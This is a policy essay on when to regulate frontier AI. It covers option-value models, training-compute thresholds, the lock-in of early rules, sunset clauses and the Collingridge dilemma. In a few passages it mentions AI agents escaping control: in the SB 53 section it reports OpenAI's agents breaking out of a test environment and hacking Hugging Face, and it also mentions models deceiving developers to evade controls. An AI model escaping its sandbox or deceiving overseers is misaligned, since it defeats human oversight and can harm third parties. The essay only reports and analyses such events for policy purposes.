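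Faster growth calls for slower adoption here for two reasons. It makes a disaster worse, because the damage grows with the technology. It also means a short delay loses a smaller share of the technology's total value, because more of that value lies in the distant future. This result holds only when the damage is larger than the benefits; when it is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

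In this model, the value of waiting is an argument for regulation. Private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

Their result does not apply easily to short timelines, though. With their numbers, five years without a disaster reduce the estimated chance of one only from 20 percent to about 16 percent, so waiting a few years would reveal very little. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which they set at 4 percent, and some definitions of transformative AI involve growth several times faster than that. Finally, the model covers only how widely people use AI, so it leaves out risks from development, such as an AI system escaping during testing.

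The assumption about learning matters most. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes that information arrives with time, whatever people decide. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops this assumption and compares learning in a laboratory, which takes only time, with learning from use, where wider adoption makes the harm more likely to show up.

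Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. If full adoption would reveal the harm, and the planner could then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to about 39 percent. Between those two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is worth keeping.

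The table shows how learning changes the best rate of early adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI if there were no prospect of learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

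Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which have precedents and can often be repaired. For these, he has a good argument against keeping AI out of use until researchers understand it. The argument would be much less persuasive for a harm that killed millions of people, because learning from use would then mean learning from the catastrophe.

Regulators may be able to get some of the benefit of use without full adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must start with a limited trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, find that when a regulator does not know how people will learn about the danger, a speed limit that adapts over time gives the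 best worst-case guarantee. Both proposals would have to be in force before the learning began.

### Risk ceilings and development deadlines

In the models above, learning happens while people wait or use the technology. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan treats it instead as research that uses computing power. A laboratory divides its growing supply of that power among customers, research to make AI models more capable, and research to make them safer. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. It has to make both promises before it knows how productive safety research will be.

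Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group estimates that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of losing control along the way. Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower figures.

Without any safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if safety research gets all the computing power, so they need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than about 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling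 and the deadline.

Gan also describes a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At that level of productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. The model assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, and it does not include the rival's own decisions.

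Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies simple rules that fix the share of computing power for each use. In the cases he tested, a regulator that commits to one of these rules without knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one that knows, so waiting to find out has little option value. The exception is when safety research also makes models more capable.

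Waiting could also leave too little time to legislate. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the full-speed risk comes in the last 3 of the 18 months, and the risk passes the ceiling at about month 13. A pause that starts after that is too late to keep the risk under the ceiling as promised. If a legislature started work when AI first automated software engineering and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, its law would take effect about a month before the risk passed the ceiling. At the pace of New York's RAISE Act, even counting only the time after passage, the law would take effect as the 18 months ended.

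## Rules made too early, and learning by regulating

People who make the lock-in argument think a rule written now will regulate the wrong thing, because AI is changing so fast, and will stay in force long after the mistake is obvious, because lawmakers usually can't revise it easily. If they can, the case for waiting is much weaker.

Neither claim alone is a case against regulating early. A badly aimed rule does little damage if lawmakers fix it within six months, and a good rule that lasts for decades is not a problem. Even together, the claims justify passing nothing only if the bad rule would be worse than no rule or would block a better one.

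Kevin Frazier, one of the three writers whom Salib criticized, and Gregory Dickinson, another legal scholar, argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute exists, companies reorganize their business around it, and the people who work on compliance become a constituency for keeping it. A rule in one large market can also spread to others. Their example is California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture, which manufacturers across the country met with flame-retardant chemicals that later turned out to be potentially toxic. California did not replace the test that had led to their use until 2013.

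Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, in which courts apply old standards such as reasonable care to new facts. They grant that courts can be slow, but think that can be better than locking in mistakes. Relying on courts works for defamation or a car accident, where a court can compensate the victim, but much less well for an accident that kills thousands of people. On a short timeline, the first important rulings might also come after transformative AI arrives.

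Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes a narrower version of this argument in *A Moving Target*, published just after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. He argues that nobody knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, or even whether a law should apply to models, to the larger systems built around them, or to companies. He doubts that lawmakers can predict the answer, since the same chips can serve many kinds of AI and economic effects show up late. But he supports transparency rules and opposed the moratorium, because lawmakers might suddenly need to act. He also admits that by the time they are sure which kind of AI deserves their attention, it may be too late. He concludes that advocates need better ideas, whereas Dickinson and Frazier think doing nothing may be best.

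### Thresholds that measure the wrong thing

The best evidence that early AI rules are poorly targeted comes from training-compute thresholds, which apply a law to a model if its developer used more than a certain number of computing operations to train it. When lawmakers chose these thresholds, more training reliably produced more capable models. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this made it possible to predict roughly how capable a model would be, and to put the burden on the few companies that could afford the largest training runs.

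Training compute became a poorer guide to a model's abilities once developers began letting models reason for longer at run time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. Ansari compared threshold rules from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none attached any duty to computing power used at run time.

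Training has also become more efficient. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who opposes slowing AI down) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a threshold set in computing power would therefore have to keep falling. If a dangerous ability now takes ten times as much computing power as the threshold, developers could reach it without crossing the threshold after about 25 months at the slow end of that range, or about 7 months at the fast end. Seven months is less time than California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

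*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic in December 2026, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold.

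The three state laws set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so SB 53 would not require a safety report when the company releases one of them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful developer could stop publishing them.

Critics of thresholds had mostly worried about the opposite mistake, covering too many models. Dickinson and Frazier wrote in 2025 that many more models than lawmakers intended had passed the thresholds or soon would. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, also concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

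The same threshold can cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Raising it would miss more dangerous models, while lowering it would cover more harmless ones. This suggests that the measure itself is poor and that no choice of number would fix it.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination and leaves decisions about safeguards to later tests. It also recommends that regulators update the number and combine it with other measures. Such a filter should be set low, because later tests can clear a harmless model that it flags, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches those tests. By this standard, the EU's threshold has aged better than the American one. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed lowering the American threshold to a tenth of its current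 level, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報).

Finding a better measure is hard. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects efficiency gains, which a count of operations ignores, and can reveal sudden changes of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss one of the main sources of recent progress.

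### Laws overtaken by events

The European Union had to change the AI Act's focus while still drafting it. The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a single model could now serve thousands of uses. Negotiators added duties on general-purpose models, with a compute threshold, before they reached their deal in December 2023. Then reasoning models arrived, and officials used a code of practice to adapt the new duties. Leicht thinks the EU kept writing rules for the technology of the day, only for the technology to change. Caputo adds that even the word "model" has become a liability, since risks increasingly come from "systems" and "agents" built on top of models.

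This is good evidence for the first half of the lock-in argument, but it counts somewhat against the second. The negotiators noticed the problem and changed the text. They could do so partly because the law took so long to pass. If the EU had moved faster, it might have had to amend an act already in force.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clearer case of a law that targeted the wrong technology and is still in force. The music industry feared digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of recordings. Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that prevented copies of copies, and made their manufacturers and importers pay a 2 percent royalty. Digital tape never became popular. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia launched the Rio, a portable MP3 player, and record companies sued under the act. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the act did not cover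 the Rio, because it copied music from computer hard drives, which hold much besides music.

The act fits both halves of the lock-in argument, but it seems to have done little harm. MP3 players flourished because the law didn't cover them, and record companies had no less protection against them than if Congress had done nothing. The furniture standard did more harm because manufacturers had to follow it.

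An AI disclosure law that misses some models is more like the Audio Home Recording Act. The main danger of such a law is that legislators may think they have dealt with a problem when they have not. A licensing law that forced hundreds of harmless models through the wrong tests would be more like the furniture standard. The lock-in argument is therefore much stronger against that kind of licensing law, and people who use it against both kinds of law need to show what harm a disclosure law would do.

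### How long bad rules last

Laws and the agencies that administer them are less permanent than people often assume. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62 percent of the US federal agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997. This is weaker evidence about laws, since a law can outlive the agency that enforced it.

AI rules have been unusually easy to change so far. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU amended the AI Act in about seven months. All three changes loosened or postponed the rules. This is a tiny sample, and the rules had little time to build constituencies that would defend them. Still, these early cases look more like strict rules failing to last than strict rules becoming hard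 to change.

The reporting threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, did outlast the order. California's legislators used it in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. Dickinson and Frazier warn about this kind of lock-in, in which one rule becomes the template for others. The threshold's spread also shows that a rule's mistakes can remain after the rule is repealed.

Dickinson and Frazier suggest three remedies for lawmakers who insist on legislating. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause keeps a law from taking effect until, for example, the regulator has enough expertise. A mandatory review checks whether the law has reduced the harm it was meant to reduce.

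Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress soon made 14 of them permanent. Congress let the federal assault weapons ban lapse in 2004. Sunsets seem to produce real revision when everyone loses if the law lapses. For example, roughly every five years since 1992, Congress has renewed and revised the law that lets the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies for reviews. The agency needs the money, and the companies want their drugs reviewed. A frontier AI law might not have that advantage, because a company that disliked it could wait for it to expire.

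Sunset clauses are harder to set well when timelines are short. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, a five-year sunset on a law passed in 2027 would come too late to correct a mistake beforehand. A two-year sunset might remove a useful law when the danger is greatest. Sunrise clauses add to a lead time that may already be too long. Of the three remedies, an early review probably suits short timelines best, provided that someone can act on its findings.

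Delegated powers let an agency change details of a law without a new statute. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its training-compute threshold when technology makes this necessary, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Caputo notes that the Commission can also decide that a particular model poses systemic risk, whatever its training compute. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. If the legislature acted on the first recommendation through an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition would apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 took effect.

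Such a power may go unused. Ansari's September 2026 comparison still lists the EU threshold at its original 10^25. That number has held up fairly well, so leaving it unchanged may have been right, and the power has not yet been seriously tested.

### Fewer years, but decisive ones

Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 may still have reason to worry about locking in a bad rule. The rule would have only a year or two to do damage before the world changed completely, but those might be the most important years in history. A rule that distorted what happened in them could do far more harm than one that wasted money for decades.

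Which of these is right depends on the kind of damage the rule does. Suppose lawmakers pass a bad rule and need two years to fix it. The rule is in force for a tenth of the remaining time if transformative AI is 20 years away, but for two-thirds of it if transformative AI is three years away. A rule that only wastes money on paperwork costs about the same in both cases. But a rule that diverts safety researchers to the wrong problems, or slows a careful developer more than a careless one, could do much more damage when only three years remain.

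On the other hand, if lawmakers never fix the rule, it does 20 years of damage before transformative AI in the first case and only three in the second. So short timelines weaken the claim that bad rules last too long, but strengthen the claim that early rules regulate the wrong things, because it is harder to write accurate rules for a technology that changes faster. Someone with short timelines can worry about thresholds that go out of date within months, but has little reason to worry about a repeat of the furniture standard, which did its damage over nearly four decades.

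Rules about who controls AI are an exception. If a law gives one agency or a few companies control over powerful systems, and they keep that control after transformative AI arrives, the law's effects might last indefinitely, no matter how short the timeline was.

The same reasoning applies to missing rules. Two years without a useful rule would be a small part of a 20-year wait for transformative AI, but most of a three-year one.

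### How the absence of rules can become permanent

Waiting keeps options open only if lawmakers can still act later, and the economist Steven Callander doubts that they will be able to. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, describes a race between policymakers and a growing industry. Policymakers learn what AI does mainly by watching people use it, so they have to let the industry grow to learn. But as the industry grows, it gains money, employees, voters and public sympathy, which it can use to block regulation. By the time policymakers know which rules would be best, they may no longer have the power to impose them. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US elections.

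Events since then only partly support Callander. AI companies have succeeded in weakening particular bills. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. But the industry has been unable to stop state regulation altogether, even with White House support.

Peter Barnett is also less pessimistic about company influence. He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He considers the influence of AI companies reversible, but thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. He rates five others as almost impossible to undo, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. These ratings are his judgments, but they suggest that some changes that happen while lawmakers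 wait may last longer than changes in political power.

Callander proposes that legislators decide early which agency will regulate AI, even if they don't yet know what it should require. A new agency would be harder for an existing industry to capture, and one with clear authority would prevent companies from choosing the friendliest of several regulators. The proposal is a useful answer to the lock-in argument because it settles who will make the rules while leaving their content open. It would not satisfy people who distrust the agency itself.

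Legislators can also deliberately lock in an absence of rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Leicht thinks the contest was much closer than the vote suggests, and the lopsided result came only after a compromise on a shorter moratorium collapsed. Republican leaders then tried to add preemption of state laws to the annual defense bill, but dropped it in December 2025. Within days, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The 2026 bills mostly offered federal duties, such as the Obernolte–Trahan bill's disclosure rules, in exchange for preemption.

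A moratorium is also a law made early, under the same uncertainty as any other. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) argues for a moratorium partly on the grounds that a law, once passed, "will become very hard to amend or remove." The same concern applies to a moratorium. Its supporters can reply that it would expire on its own and would not create compliance work. But a ten-year moratorium enacted in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, well beyond the date by which people with short timelines expect transformative AI.

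Temporary bans don't always end on time either. In 1998 Congress imposed a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access, then kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. This is only one case, and a ban on taxes is more popular than a ban on safety laws would be. But the Obernolte–Trahan bill would also suspend state laws for three years, and someone who supports it because it is temporary should want a good reason to think the suspension would end.

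A person who opposes early rules because of lock-in should therefore also oppose, as Leicht does, preemption that replaces state laws with nothing. If preemption comes with a federal rule, the question is instead whether that rule is better than the state laws it replaces, and how easily Congress could improve it.

### What regulators learn from sandboxes and successive rules

A flawed early rule may be worth having if regulators learn from it. The most studied example of learning by regulating is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

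Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 companies ran tests, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017). About 90 percent of the companies in the first round continued toward a wider launch. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used companies' different entry dates to estimate the sandbox's effect on them. Companies that entered raised 15 percent more capital afterward than those that did not, and their probability of raising capital rose by 50 percent.

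These are benefits to companies, and the numbers are weak evidence of what the regulator learned or whether it wrote better rules. The regulator also chose which companies to admit, so the 90 percent figure may partly reflect good selection. A failed test of a frontier model could also harm people who had nothing to do with it, whereas a failed payment app harms a few customers, who can get their money back.

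Utah opened an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in July 2024 and had it study mental-health chatbots first. By May 2025 a law on those chatbots was in force. It requires that users be told they are talking to AI, and it limits the sale of users' health data. Regulators can therefore turn what they learn into law within a year, at least for a narrow use of AI that meets little opposition.

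A sandbox also presupposes some rules. Companies enter partly to get relief from duties or more certainty about how regulators will apply them. If developers have no duties, a regulator has much less to offer them.

China has learned by issuing rules and replacing them. On November 25, 2022, its internet regulator published rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images and sound) that required providers to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, cites the rules as a striking case of rapid obsolescence. Even the term "deep synthesis" fell out of use. But the regulator had new rules for generative AI in force by August 15, 2023, less than nine months after publishing the old ones. After public comment, it softened a draft requirement that providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data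 to one that they take effective measures to improve it. More detailed labeling rules followed in 2025.

Neuillé is right that the first rules were poorly targeted, but China was not stuck with them. The regulator kept the idea of labeling and changed much of the rest. An American legislature could not easily revise rules as quickly, because China's regulator can issue binding rules without a new statute. The Chinese rules also deal mainly with content rather than catastrophic accidents. Still, their revision supports delegating rulemaking powers to a regulator more than it supports waiting to regulate.

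### What the first reporting duties have revealed

California designed SB 53 partly as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose advisers included Dean Ball, describes it as an attempt to escape the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies choose their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about how well these work, and allows the government to check their claims. The results could inform stricter or better-targeted rules.

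The most useful lesson so far has come from an incident that SB 53 did not cover. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody could therefore fall outside both definitions. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, said California should have kept his earlier, stricter bill.

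Both sides can cite this episode. It confirms that legislators writing in 2025 did not foresee which incidents would matter in 2026. But having the law turned a general worry about bad definitions into a specific problem that the legislature can now fix. And because the flaw was that the law required too little, it hardly supports the view that California should have required nothing.

California's first public summary of reported incidents is not due until January 2027, so nobody outside the state government can yet judge how much it has learned from the reports. The EU collects more information. Providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches the EU's threshold, and those that follow the code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most advanced models. But they only have to publish summaries, and the Commission's enforcement powers date only from August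 2026. European officials may have learned a good deal that is not yet public.

### Whether learning needs binding duties

Much of what the public knew about frontier AI in December 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose it. OpenAI published an account of its agents' attack. Anthropic's disclosure about training compute exposed the weakness of the 10^26 threshold more than any report required by SB 53 did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. So regulators can learn important things without imposing binding duties on companies.

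But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to leave out. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate reason, and it allowed METR to say that there were redactions. Still, lawmakers who read the assessment could see METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

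A legal duty could deal with this conflict by requiring companies to show sensitive evidence to officials in confidence. It would also cover companies that prefer to disclose nothing. Voluntary disclosure probably gives a biased sample, because the developers most willing to be examined provide the most information. So binding duties seem necessary for reliable learning, though officials could learn something without them.

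The rules do not have to be burdensome. A requirement to report training compute, for example, could have shown California during 2026 that its threshold was missing some of the most advanced models, before Anthropic disclosed this in December. Dickinson and Frazier object that reports are useless if the government lacks the expertise to read them, and they cite federal environmental impact statements, which can cost from $250,000 to $2 million each with little evidence of benefit. Their objection is a good reason to hire experts as well as require reports, but a weaker reason to do neither, because officials will find it hard to develop expertise without reports to study.

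Learning also has to be fast enough to matter, and most of the delay comes after the information arrives. The state laws give companies at most 15 days to report a serious incident. But if a report in January 2027 showed that a definition was wrong, an ordinary California bill would probably not correct it until January 2028, when Amodei's forecast window would be half over. Outside checks may take longer. California passed laws in 2026 to certify independent AI auditors, but their registry does not have to be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

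If transformative AI were five years away, California could learn from its law and revise it perhaps twice before then. If it were two years away, California could revise the law once at most, and a state that began with no law would probably spend that time passing its first. An agency that could change definitions itself, as the Commission can change the EU's threshold, might make several revisions in the same period.

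## The Collingridge dilemma on a short clock

Learning about a technology helps only if people can still change it. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they often can't. People usually cite his book for this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, and leave out his solution. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation mention the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

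### The two horns

Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people know too little about the harm it will do to justify restricting it. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow." He called the first problem the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in gasoline or the demand for oil. These effects are now well known, but hard to do much about.

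Collingridge's main explanation for the control horn was entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it eventually means changing many of them too. A city giving up cars might have to move its shops and homes as well as its roads. Entrenchment makes a technology difficult to control even if no company lobbies against controls.

Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles Collingridge identified. Companies or countries that compete to move fastest along one path may stop considering alternatives. Experts can become dogmatic about a technology and shield it from criticism. Projects that need expensive equipment, specialized infrastructure and long lead times are slow to change. Frontier AI seems to involve at least competition and expensive equipment.

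Forecasts can entrench a technology too. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built extra supply, people responded by using more, and the forecast then looked correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Short timelines might have a similar effect. If companies build data centers because they expect transformative AI by 2030, their spending makes it more likely to arrive by then, and makes it harder to change course if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

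### Choosing what is easy to correct

Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to escape the dilemma by improving prediction for a new technology, which is what most attempts do. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people will always make mistakes and can never fully justify a decision in advance. They should therefore prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He defined a decision as easy to correct if a mistake in it would come to light quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and be quick and cheap to fix.

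Collingridge favored small steps and wanted people to avoid decisions that they could not take that way. He preferred many small units to a few big ones, and low fixed costs where nobody knows what a remedy would cost. He also admitted that flexibility is expensive, since a country that builds many small power stations gives up the savings from building a few large ones.

The option-value calculations that economists use require some probability that the valley is valuable or the AI is dangerous. Collingridge thought such numbers were misleading early in a technology's life, and he offered correctability as a way to choose without them.

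Croy doubts that anyone can do without prediction. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. A developer who accepts that correctability is worth some expense still has to decide how much to build in, and that depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Croy also thinks that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for an AIDS cure.

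This objection seems right, but it is weaker for AI than for the car. People who expect transformative AI soon and fear a catastrophe already have a rough prediction. Croy accepts that when people can foresee serious dangers, correctability and slower development may be worth their drawbacks.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's picture of outsiders trying to control a technology whose consequences they cannot predict. They argue that researchers now pursue practical goals from the start, so outsiders can examine those goals before the consequences appear. Their argument applies well to AI because the leading companies openly say they are trying to build AGI. Outsiders cannot tell from that goal how a model will fail, but they still have more information than anyone had about the car in 1908.

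### When knowledge or control is better than expected

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson tested the dilemma against several decades of experience. He found that the dilemma is real but varies a great deal. He writes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", so when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, for example, regulators know enough to act.

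In other cases, strong control made up for weak knowledge. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, because engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of a rare disaster. Yet Parson counts its operation as a success, apart from Chernobyl. A few competent organizations ran the plants, designers added several layers of protection, and almost everyone agreed that strict safety rules were needed. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments combining DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules. Parson concedes that a good outcome in such cases might also have been luck.

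Parson put AI among the harder cases. It covers many different capabilities, its effects depend on what people do with it, and a rule aimed at "AI" could easily cover too much or too little. But he wrote before ChatGPT existed, and the development of frontier models now looks more like nuclear power in one important respect, since a few companies do it in very large facilities. That resemblance will weaken if those companies publish their models, or if training becomes cheap enough for many others. Parson makes a similar point about gene-editing kits that cost about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists have a capability, the only choices left are to intervene earlier, in research, or to hope for the best.

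### The pacing problem

A related idea is the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), citing the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others, defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. In 2009 the writer Larry Downes described it as a law of modern life that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change "incrementally". Adam Thierer, who opposes most early regulation of technology, identifies three causes in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018): capabilities keep growing, people quickly get used to new tools and want better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting.

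Thierer considers the Collingridge dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem, with early control as its implied solution. But a legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem and still not know what an early law should require. Collingridge also wanted decisions that people could correct at any stage, which is not quite the same as early control.

Thierer expects society to "muddle through", as it has before. That view is closer to Collingridge's than Thierer suggests. The political scientist Charles Lindblom, who wrote "The Science of Muddling Through" in 1959, strongly influenced Collingridge. But Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would allow them to muddle through. People can muddle through with social media because its mistakes are survivable, but perhaps not with a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

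People can also exaggerate how far law has to lag behind technology. *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry about this lag to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever society does. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which collected expert opinions on European AI policy, one respondent called the lag "an old argument and not universally true" and thought regulation should set out values and expectations that new technologies have to meet. Lawmakers don't need to know how the next model will work to forbid a developer from endangering the public, though someone still has to judge whether a particular precaution is enough.

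### Why neither horn settles when to act

People who want to wait rely on the prediction horn. For example, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate more often than not "outruns its justification". Critics of delay rely on the control horn. Callander, for instance, warns that a growing AI industry will become powerful enough to block regulation. Amodei also drew on the dilemma in June 2026. A review of a book on global AI governance, *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), mentions both horns, saying that early action is easy but uncertain, while delay brings clarity but makes action harder.

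The prediction horn is a reason to expect mistakes in an early rule, and the control horn is a reason to expect trouble later. Lawmakers who accept both still don't know whether a later rule will be possible or what to require now. To decide when to act, they need to know how quickly they will learn and how quickly they will lose control. Collingridge gives little help with this because, as Liebert and Schmidt note, he is not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late".

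Governments do not always act on knowledge, either. Lead in gasoline was one of the effects that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. Yet by about 1925, when the United States chose leaded gasoline, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson was warning that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The government did not stop leaded gasoline, even though it was not yet entrenched. Anyone who proposes waiting for knowledge therefore needs some reason to believe that lawmakers will act on it.

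### How short timelines shrink the interval

Suppose a technology's effects become clear at time *K* and control becomes too difficult at time *C*. Lawmakers who wait for knowledge then have *C* − *K* to act, and a new rule will be in time only if its lead time is shorter than this interval. The interval can be shorter than the warning time, because control may end before any harm occurs. For example, thieves might copy a dangerous model months before they use it.

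In an invented example, the effects become clear 40 percent of the way to transformative AI, and control becomes too difficult at 80 percent.

| Time until transformative AI | Interval for action | Law with a one-year lead time | Law with a three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8 years | 7 years to spare | 5 years to spare |
| 10 years | 4 years | 3 years to spare | 1 year to spare |
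| 5 years | 2 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year late |
| 2 years | About 10 months | About 2 months late | More than 2 years late |

In this example, waiting works only if the time until transformative AI is more than two and a half times the lead time. With the EU's lead time of just over five years, transformative AI would have to be more than about 13 years away. A shorter timeline shortens the interval but not the lead time, which depends on how legislatures work.

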